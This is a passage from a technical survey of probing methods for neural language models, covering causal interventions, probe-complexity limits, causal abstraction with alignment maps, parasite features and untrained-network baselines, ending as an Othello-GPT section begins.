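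It can also remove too much. If sentences with plural subjects tend to have other features in common, a probe for number may pick up those features too, and removing them may cause the damage. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. In "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", they changed or removed the number of "boy" in the vector at the blank. They used separately trained probes to check whether the vector still encoded the number of "boy" and whether the number of "keys" was intact.

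Each score in the table lies between 0 and 1. Completeness measures how fully the method changed or removed the targeted property, preservation measures how well it left the other property unchanged, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. Canby and colleagues call preservation "selectivity", but Hewitt and Liang use that term in a different sense. INLP is the method Elazar and colleagues used.

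| Method | Aim | Completeness | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Remove, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Change, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Change, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Change, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Change, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

These results are for the last layer. In layers 1 to 9 the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, and no method was reliable everywhere. The comparison between INLP and AlterRep is especially informative because both used the same linear probes. AlterRep moves a vector to the other side of the probes' boundaries, so that they classify a singular noun as plural.

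Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it has no natural counterpart. "Boy" has the plural "boys", but English has no version of "boy" without a number. Removing number from a vector may therefore produce something unlike anything the model normally processes. They also trained the checking probes on ordinary vectors, so the probes may be unreliable on such unusual ones, which may partly explain the low completeness scores.

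Changing a property can also give clearer evidence that the model uses it. BERT chose the correct verb form in 98.6% of cases before the edit, and AlterRep reduced this to almost zero at most settings. If the edit had simply damaged the vector, BERT should still have been right about half the time. Instead, it systematically chose the wrong form, as it would if it treated singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular.

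*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used this approach for a less obvious property, whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "the skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must agree with "skater", not the nearer "officers". The researchers altered the vector at the hidden verb to change whether it indicated a position inside the clause. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, BERT's choice of verb form then changed in line with English grammar.

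### The model's own output layer

Another way to compare what a probe can read with what the model reads is to use part of the model itself as the reader. A language model's output layer turns its final vectors into predictions of the next token, and researchers can apply the same layer directly to vectors from earlier in the network. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared this with a trained linear probe. At each layer $\ell$, they measured how much each improved on a prediction based only on how common the tokens are:

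$$D(\ell)=L_{\text{null}}-L_{\text{probe}}(\ell),\qquad U(\ell)=L_{\text{null}}-L_{\text{output}}(\ell).$$

Each $L$ is an average cross-entropy. $D$ is the decodable information, and $U$ is the used information. $D$ estimates the V-information about the next token for linear probes. The difference $D-U$ is the information that the probe can extract but the output layer cannot.

In a seven-billion-parameter model, $D$ was already positive in the early layers and rose until it levelled off. $U$ started below zero, which means the output layer's predictions from early vectors were worse than predictions based on token frequencies. $U$ caught up with $D$ only in later layers.

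Dai and colleagues studied what changes in a model when further training makes it reveal which competition mathematics problems it had already been trained on. One method, reinforcement learning, rewarded the model for reconstructing the solutions. Across the training methods they tested, $D$ changed by at most 0.10 nats, while reinforcement learning lowered $U$ by as much as 0.83 nats. At the last layer, one version of reinforcement learning lowered $U$ by 0.18 to 0.20 nats less for problems the model had seen than for others. $D$ showed no comparable difference, so a linear probe alone would have largely missed the effect.

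The name "used information" overstates what $U$ measures, though. $U$ describes the model's actual prediction only at the last layer, because the model does not apply its output layer to earlier vectors. Later layers may also use information in those vectors that the output layer cannot extract. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the gap at early layers partly reflects this mismatch, so they concentrate on how the gap changes with training. To find out which layers caused the effect, they also copied internal states between runs of the model, which is a form of intervention.

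Information can even reach the output without affecting the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the models' internal vectors could predict nearly everything about the image, including the colours of objects the question had not mentioned. The researchers then probed only the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens.

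With only the scores for "yes" and "no", the probe could mainly predict things that affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. With more of the highest scores, it could also predict whether the sphere was metal or rubber and, to some extent, what else was in the picture. The answer "yes" doesn't depend on the sphere's material, so finding a property at the very end of the network still doesn't show that the model used it to answer.

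### What it takes to represent a property

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree does not use them to keep track of its age. Philosophers have long distinguished carrying information from representing something. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) applies this distinction to mutual information, which can be high between a system's states and a property even if none of those states represents the property. Representation also requires the system's later operations to be sensitive to what the state is about.

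Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns this distinction into tests for language models. Harding proposes that a model's vectors represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- **Information:** the vectors carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a vector can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

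A network meets the information criterion for a property if some probe predicts that property well enough on new examples. Harding justifies this with Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound on mutual information. But an injective network meets the criterion for every property that the sentence determines, by Pimentel and colleagues' theorem. Whether the network represents such a property therefore depends on the other two criteria.

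To test for use, a researcher changes a vector so that the rest of the network can read less about the property from it, and checks whether the model does worse on the task. Nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network reads the vector, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. If $h$ is the original vector and $a(h)$ the changed one, then

$$H(g(a(h)))>H(g(h))$$

must hold for every successful probe $g$ that plausibly resembles the network's own way of reading the property. Here $H$ is the entropy of the probe's prediction. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 before the change and 0.5 afterwards, for instance, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The change should also leave other properties alone, which, as Canby and colleagues found, is hard to achieve.

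The third criterion is meant to explain errors. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. It may do so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if a vector can misrepresent a word's part of speech. Harding proposes to test for misrepresentation by editing the vector to change which label the rest of the network reads from it. If making "waltzes" look like a noun led BERT to classify the sentence as grammatical, that would support the explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a network that compares pairs of inputs, and attributes one of the network's wrong answers to misrepresenting two different inputs as the same.

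Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts most of this but makes two objections. The first is that Harding's criteria always refer to a particular task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from the railway station to a shopping centre, and also how they get between any other two places in the city. In the same way, a representation should help explain a model's behaviour in every task where the property matters. Yetman therefore requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state carrying the information plays a causal role in that behaviour.

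This demand is reasonable, but meeting it requires more evidence than the experiments above provide. Lasri and colleagues showed that BERT uses a subject's number to choose a verb form. They did not test whether it uses the same directions to choose between "he" and "they" in a later sentence. Until someone tests this, a claim limited to verb agreement is safer.

Yetman's second objection is that the misrepresentation criterion is unnecessary. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can rely on a map that gets only the highways right. So the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. These examples do not count against Harding's criterion as stated, because it requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The driver's map meets that requirement because it misrepresents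 the side streets, even if the driver never notices. Harding also says that misrepresentation usually, but not always, makes performance worse.

On both accounts, a probe cannot establish representation without evidence about the rest of the system. Researchers still have to choose a probe, however. Harding's test for use depends on which probes count as plausible stand-ins for the network. Harding suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both limits as provisional and leaves the full answer open.

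## Whether any limit on the probe can be justified

Every reply to the objection limits the probe or penalizes its complexity. V-information requires a probe family, codelength requires a prior, and Harding's test for use requires a list of probes that could plausibly stand in for the network. All injective networks score the same without such a limit, but the choice of limit can change the result. In the example of the exclusive-or of two bits, linear probes extract no information about it, while MLPs extract a full bit. A critic can fairly ask why anyone should accept one limit rather than another.

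### The case for linear probes

Most researchers choose linear probes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio gave the classic reason in 2016, in one of the first probing studies of neural networks. A network that classifies images ends in a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to arrange the information in a form it can use. Alain and Bengio found that objects became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers.

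This argument covers the answer that the network learned to give, at the layer that gives that answer. It does not obviously extend to parts of speech in the sixth layer of a language model, because nobody trained the model to make them linearly separable there, and the seventh layer, which receives the sixth layer's vectors, is not linear. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez made a similar criticism of simple probes in 2019.

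Preferring simpler probes also gives no reason to stop at linear ones, which can be restricted further. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) restricted probes of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$ by limiting either the rank of $W$ or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which roughly measures the size of the matrix. Under the tightest limits, one-hot vectors were the best for part-of-speech tagging. They encode only a word's identity, but they do so directly, and a very simple probe can use little else. Taken at face value, the result would mean that one-hot vectors represent grammar better than BERT does.

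The comparison may slightly favor the one-hot vectors. Pimentel and colleagues trained these vectors together with the probe but kept all other representations fixed, so the norm of $W$ may not reflect everything this probe learned. Even so, choosing for simplicity alone rewards whatever is easiest to look up, and choosing for accuracy alone leads back to the original objection.

### The whole accuracy–complexity curve

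Pimentel and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the whole trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes for a representation form a curve called the Pareto frontier. One representation dominates another if it allows higher accuracy at every level of complexity. The area under a representation's curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the curve in one number.

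They measured complexity in several ways. One, which works for any kind of probe, is to shuffle the training labels and count how many the probe can memorise. This resembles a control task, except that each occurrence of a word gets its own label and the probe is scored on the training data rather than on new examples.

The curves for part-of-speech tagging did not show an advantage for BERT. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors dominated BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues thought the task was too easy, since a dictionary that looked up each word's label from the training data tagged 86% of English words correctly. They recommended harder tasks, such as predicting the whole parse tree. The table shows the hypervolumes for that task, with complexity measured by memorisation.

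| Language | Random vector per word | One-hot | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT now leads in every language except Marathi, which has very little training data. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing the property being probed. This finding is useful for choosing what to probe, but it does not settle how to limit a probe.

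The curve also leaves researchers with a choice, because the ranking of representations can depend on how they scale complexity. Suppose that complexity runs from 0 to 1. Probes on representation A reach 60% accuracy at complexity 0.2 and 90% at 0.5, while probes on B reach 80% at 0.2 and never improve. The areas under the curves are $0.3\times0.6+0.5\times0.9=0.63$ for A and $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ for B. Squaring the complexity scale keeps all the probes in the same order but moves the steps to 0.04 and 0.25. The areas become 0.80 for A and 0.77 for B, so the ranking reverses.

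Dominance is more robust because it depends only on the order of the probes, but two measures of complexity can still order them differently. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure affects the findings, that a researcher can "hack" a prior to favour certain probes, and that measuring a probe's complexity remains an open problem. They also advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve.

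### Letting the research goal decide

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, object that a single trade-off cannot serve every purpose. They compare probing with neuroscience, where researchers had long trained classifiers on brain activity. Neuroscientists call one familiar mistake "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough classifier could identify objects from retinal activity even though the retina does not recognise objects. The data-processing inequality applies here too, since later stages of vision cannot contain information about the scene that the retina lacked.

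Ivanova and colleagues distinguish five goals, each with its own consequences for the probe.

| Goal | Appropriate limit |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a property can be predicted at all | None |
| Find out which of two sets of properties fits the vectors better | None in principle, but the probe should predict the vectors from the properties |
| Find something to change in an intervention | None in theory |
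| Find out whether later parts of the network can easily use the property | The probe should imitate those parts |
| Find out how the network arranges the property | The probe's form is the hypothesis, and simpler forms are more interesting |

For the second goal, they reverse the usual direction and predict the vectors from the property, because two properties may be equally easy to predict from the vectors while one explains far more of the variation in them. But a list of every letter in a sentence would explain more of the variation than the sentence's syntax does, just because the list contains more information, so the comparison needs care.

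Most replies to the objection concern the fourth goal, for which linear probes are only a convenient approximation. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most transformations between layers are non-linear, as are many computations in the branches of real neurons. A limit based on the component that receives the representation, as in the architectural bottleneck principle, suits this goal better.

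Linear probes are best justified under the fifth goal. If a researcher claims that a linear function separates nouns from verbs in some layer, a linear probe tests exactly that claim, so the limit needs no further argument. The claim can also distinguish between injective networks, since two networks may preserve the same sentences while only one makes nouns and verbs linearly separable. But a failed linear probe shows only that no linear function separates nouns from verbs in that layer. To conclude that the network lacks a usable representation of the property, the researcher would have to know that networks represent such properties linearly.

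### Features that are not linear

The assumption that language models represent features linearly is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence against its strictest form. In 2021, Jennifer White and colleagues found that a non-linear version of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered syntax better than the linear version with the same number of parameters. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that models place numbers on a helix.

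A circular representation is only a partial obstacle to linear probes. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear probe can identify the day, because each point lies furthest out in its own direction. But it cannot separate Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday from the other four days, because no straight line divides the circle that way. An experiment that looks for a single direction would miss most of the structure. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued in 2024 that linearity concerns how features add and scale, and that a linear feature may have several dimensions.

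*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also counts the circle as linear. It reports clearly non-linear "onion" representations in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences. But according to the paper, as of August 2025 nobody had found a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation played the role of a variable in the model's computation. This makes linear probes a reasonable first choice, but it is weak evidence for a general rule because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

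### Causal abstraction

Interventions might seem to avoid the problem, because the evidence comes from the network's behaviour rather than from a classifier's score. Researchers change part of a vector and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Causal abstraction develops this idea into a test of whether a network implements a given algorithm.

The prompt "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". An algorithm could solve this in two steps. It first stores in a variable whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then names the other person. If we replace the variable's value with the one from a prompt where the first person is the giver, the algorithm acts as if Juana were the giver and answers "Kristi".

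An interchange intervention does the same to the network. The researcher runs the network on both prompts, copies the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds the variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the network now predicts "Kristi", its output matches the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. In this task, guessing between the two names gives 50%.

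The researcher still has to find the part of the vector that holds the variable. Suppose that a network stores two variables $u$ and $v$ as the entries $h=(u+v,\,u-v)$. Copying the first entry from one run to another transfers neither variable cleanly. The map $\phi(h)=\left(\tfrac{h_1+h_2}{2},\tfrac{h_1-h_2}{2}\right)$ turns the vector into $(u,v)$, and then the researcher can copy $u$ alone. Such an invertible function is called an alignment map. If $k$ entries of the re-expressed vector hold the variable, the altered vector is

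$$h'=\phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{1..k},\;\phi(h_{\text{base}})_{k+1..d}\bigr),$$

where the base is the prompt whose run the researcher alters and the source is the prompt that supplies the new value.

In practice, a method called distributed alignment search finds the map by gradient descent, adjusting $\phi$ until the altered network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The alignment map is therefore trained on labelled examples, as a probe is, and researchers have to decide which functions to allow. Most use rotations, a kind of linear map, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

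### Any network matches any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on the alignment map, the test is empty. Tiago Pimentel, the first author of the 2020 objection, is one of them, and the new theorem again relies on injectivity. It makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. The network is injective at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible output, some vector would make the rest of the network produce that output.
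4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map with which every swap gives the algorithm's answer.

The proof constructs the map in two stages. The first stage gives every vector that can arise from actual inputs a new code, chosen so that any single entry of the code identifies the whole vector. This is possible because there are only countably many such vectors and uncountably many real numbers. The entry assigned to the variable "who is the giver" therefore determines every fact about the prompt, including who the giver is.

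The second stage deals with swaps. After a swap, the code has one entry from the source and the rest from the base. If the two vectors differ, no real input produces this mixture, so the inverse map can decode it into any unused vector. The mixture identifies both prompts, which determines the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some vectors make the rest of the network produce that answer, and the inverse map decodes the mixture into one of them. In the example, that vector makes the network output "Kristi". The map computes the answer, and the network's later layers only output it.

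A linear map does not have this freedom. Once we know its outputs for $d$ linearly independent vectors, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, we know its output for every vector.

The second assumption is well supported for transformers. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's output layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare. The main obstacle to applying the theorem to actual research is that the map it constructs amounts to an infinite lookup table, which no one could learn from examples.

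### What trained maps can do

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested maps they could train. Their non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, which are invertible by design and become more powerful with more layers. The language models came from Pythia, whose developers published versions from throughout training. Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn to name the recipient, while those with 31 and 70 million never do.

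With a non-linear map at the middle layer, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models also aligned with the algorithm after full training, though less accurately than at initialisation. The theorem doesn't cover any of these networks, because they don't solve the task. They can still score well because accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap, in which the map can supply the answer.

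The results were similar for small networks with three layers of 16 units. Given two pairs of vectors, each network had to output true if both pairs matched or both differed, and false if only one pair matched. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm fit the trained networks well in the first two layers but much less well in the third, which would suggest that the two results are no longer separate there. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. Networks with random weights reached more than 80%.

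The same experiments give some support to simpler maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn its task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own ability. If the simple maps had been learning the whole task themselves, they should have succeeded from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

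A second test used networks with a known algorithm. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three true-or-false comparisons. The formulas $(a\wedge b)\vee(b\wedge c)$ and $b\wedge(a\vee c)$ always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps ($\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or"). Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. They then tested both algorithms on each network at the layer that held the intermediate results. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored perfectly, while the other scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks.

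This is good evidence that powerful maps cannot distinguish the two algorithms. It is weaker evidence for linear maps, because training placed the intermediate results in particular units, where a linear map would easily find them. A network that learned the algorithm on its own might store them differently.

Learning from limited data also restricted the non-linear maps. One algorithm proposed for the small networks stored the whole first vector and made all comparisons later. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for this algorithm if its assumptions hold, but accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map, which is no better than guessing. A non-linear map fitted more than 99% of its training examples when there were only 1,000, which it could do by memorising, but it could not fit its training data when there were 1,280,000 examples.

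In the main Pythia experiments, the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When the test used new names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to such studies. The difficulty of the test also matters, however, because the small random networks passed 80% even on freshly drawn vectors.

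### Linear maps can connect unrelated features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps have a similar weakness. They consider an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. English models do not follow this rule, but a linear map can make it look as if they do.

With a linear map, swapping a single entry changes the base vector to

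$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+\langle r,\,h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}\rangle\,w.$$

The map reads its input along the direction $r$ and changes it along the direction $w$. These vectors must satisfy $\langle r,w\rangle=1$, but they need not point in the same direction.

Suppose that a model's vectors have two entries. The first is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine subjects, and no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the entry is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man" gives $(-1,-1)$ and "the woman" gives $(1,-1)$, since both take a singular verb. Let $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$. Swapping the entry from "the woman" into "the man" gives

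$$(-1,-1)+2\,(1,1)=(1,1),$$

and the model now predicts a plural verb. The map has read the subject's gender and used it to change the number of the verb, a connection that does not exist in the model. The imitation isn't complete, because a swap between two feminine subjects changes nothing and leaves the verb singular, where the invented rule requires a plural.

Sutter and colleagues call such a connection a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one if some direction separates two groups of inputs and another controls the output. The groups must also be far enough apart, relative to the variation within them, that swaps between groups change the output and swaps within a group do not. This is harder with a rotation, which has to read and write along the same direction, but they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

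The experiments used a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on just two entries. This was enough to make the gender of the subject influence the verb in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar map made the topic of a review control its sentiment. Swapping the topic between food and entertainment made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other, on average, in sentences made from words absent from the map's training data.

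The gender rule is too absurd to mislead anyone. A third case is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether adding the units digits carries a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map could.

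Further tests suggested that the map had not found the carry variable the model uses. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This small drop is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for what researchers remove. Stronger evidence came from using the same method to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. It worked for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, even though addition requires a carry to change the answer by 10 and a sensible algorithm would not use it to add any of these amounts.

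Sutter and colleagues also compared the geometry with that of a genuine case, in which the subject's number determines the verb's. In that case, the vectors for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model predicts singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. They leave open the possibility that Llama encodes a carry variable non-linearly, and they list three studies from 2026 among the growing evidence that models go beyond linear encoding. A researcher therefore risks missing a real variable by tightening the limit on the probe and creating a false one by loosening it.

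### What would justify a limit

The simplest justification is that the limit is part of the claim. The statement "a linear function of this layer predicts part of speech with 97% accuracy" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of linear probes. Problems arise when researchers shorten it to "this layer encodes part of speech", or treat a linear probe's failure as proof that the network ignores the property.

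A claim about what the network can use needs a limit on the probe based on the network, such as the architecture of the component that reads the vectors. This rules out many arbitrary choices, but the probe may still have weights that the network does not.

Independent evidence about how networks encode a certain kind of property could also justify a limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps when a researcher has reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It suggests that the close match between linear maps and Pythia's ability supports the linear hypothesis, but says this is an intuition that it cannot turn into a formal argument. Networks with known algorithms could provide such evidence, as long as their training doesn't also dictate where and how they store their variables.

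Researchers can also check a limit by testing hypotheses they know to be false. If a family of maps can align an algorithm with an untrained network, or fit an addition algorithm in which a carried one adds 7, then its success with a plausible algorithm is poor evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The same reasoning applies to probes and does not require a general theory of complexity. A family passes if it finds the variables known to be present and no others.

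Such a check has to include several kinds of false hypothesis. Testing on new names showed that the map for the random Pythia model was spurious, but testing on new words did not reveal the same problem in the map that linked a review's topic to its sentiment. The researchers recognized that link as false only because they already knew that food reviews are not inherently negative. For a hypothesis about a process that nobody understands yet, they would have to design comparable false alternatives, and a family that rules out all of them could still allow another that nobody thought to try.

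## Whether the network or the probe did the work

Alignment maps can fit an untrained network as well as a trained one, and ordinary probes have the same problem. A probe's score depends on the text, the network's architecture and training, and the probe itself. To isolate what training contributed, researchers probe a copy of the network with random weights in the same way and compare the scores.

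### Untrained baselines

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made this comparison with LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time. The language model was trained on 63 million sentences in both directions. They then trained MLP probes to predict parts of speech and supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent after training on all the labelled sentences and on only 1% of them.

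| Basis of the prediction | Part of speech, all labels | Part of speech, 1% | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Language model, first layer | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

When trained on all the labels, probes on the untrained network scored within three points of those on the language model for parts of speech and within eight for supertags. With 1% of the labels, probes on the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples, so they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away. Probes on the untrained networks did better at this than those on any trained network. Training had made it easier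 to read grammar from the vectors but harder to identify neighbouring words.

The amount of labeled data could change which network looked better. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, scored lower than the untrained network on parts of speech with all the labels (91.8%) but higher with 1% of them (80.1%). In the untrained networks, parts of speech were also easier to read from the first layer than from the second, so a difference between layers can come from the architecture alone.

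*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard methods, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The test trains the same probe on $B$ networks with random weights. If $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

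$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probe's input was the average of all the vectors in a text, and even random vectors can show which words the text contains. A linear probe can then learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment.

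In a third experiment, the researchers kept the looked-up word vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of named places from the looked-up vectors with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 by the final random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers the difference was about 25 times the spread among the random networks, so it was highly reliable, though small. Most of what the probe could read was already in the looked-up vectors.

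An untrained network can also match the probe scores of a trained one that has clearly learned something. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a transformer trained to design molecules. For every chemical property, the untrained version scored within 0.036 of the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate promising molecules, so these probes were insensitive to what it had learned.

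Other methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features that show up in a few raw entries of a model's vectors. On its scale, where 0.5 is chance, Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 after training and 0.61 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.76 and 0.60, and Mistral 7B scored 0.84 and 0.68. Of 175 features, the search found none in the random Qwen and Gemma models and 11 in the random Mistral. The paper used only one set of random weights per model, so it does not show how much the random scores vary from one set to another.

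The result can depend on how researchers randomise the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's vectors from a small number of active units. Another language model describes what activates each unit, and a score measures how well the description predicts when the unit activates. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random Pythia models. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the initial weights did.

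Heap and colleagues did find that units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but mostly remained specific to one or a few in the random models. The average score did not reflect this difference because a unit that responds to only one word is easy to describe.

Researchers may also have to train part of the baseline. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models represent who did what to whom. Its probe needs trainable word vectors to handle an unfamiliar input format, so the baseline gets trainable word vectors too, and only the layers above them stay random. The paper then reports

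$$\frac{F_{\text{frozen}}-F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}}-F_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $F$ is an accuracy measure called F1, for the frozen pretrained layers, the random layers and a fully fine-tuned model. If these were 60, 40 and 80, the result would be 0.5. Without the random baseline, the frozen model would appear to reach three-quarters of the full model's performance.

### Why random layers help a linear probe

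It may seem enough to show that a linear probe does better on a network's vectors than on its raw input. But even random layers can make a property linearly readable. Take the earlier example of two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose exclusive-or no linear probe can extract. Suppose that an untrained layer passes on both bits and adds one ReLU unit with arbitrary weights:

$$u=\max(0,\;0.7x_1+0.4x_2-0.5).$$

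| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $u$ | Exclusive-or | $2x_1+x_2-5u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can now compute the exclusive-or exactly. Many other weights would have worked too. The unit only has to satisfy

$$u(1,1)-u(1,0)-u(0,1)+u(0,0)\neq 0,$$

which means that the effect of one bit on the unit depends on the other bit. The same unit also lets the probe compute whether both bits are 1, as $2.5u-0.5x_1$. The layer has learned neither function. It supplies a non-linear ingredient, and the probe learns from the labels how to use it.

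With more random units, a linear probe can fit more complicated functions, though it may need many examples to find the right combination. Engineers use this in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network unchanged and train only a simple classifier on top. Zhang and Bowman point out that probing an untrained LSTM is the same procedure. Random attention can also help the probe, because it mixes information about neighbouring words into each vector.

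An untrained network with the same architecture provides both kinds of help, so it is a better baseline than the raw input. If a probe does better on the trained network than on the untrained one, this shows that training made the property easier to extract. But training might only have produced a clearer record of the input, from which a powerful probe works out the property by itself. Researchers have examined this possibility most closely in small artificial worlds, where they know every rule.

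### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A new disc flips all opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour. The state of a square therefore depends on much of the game so far, not just on who played there.

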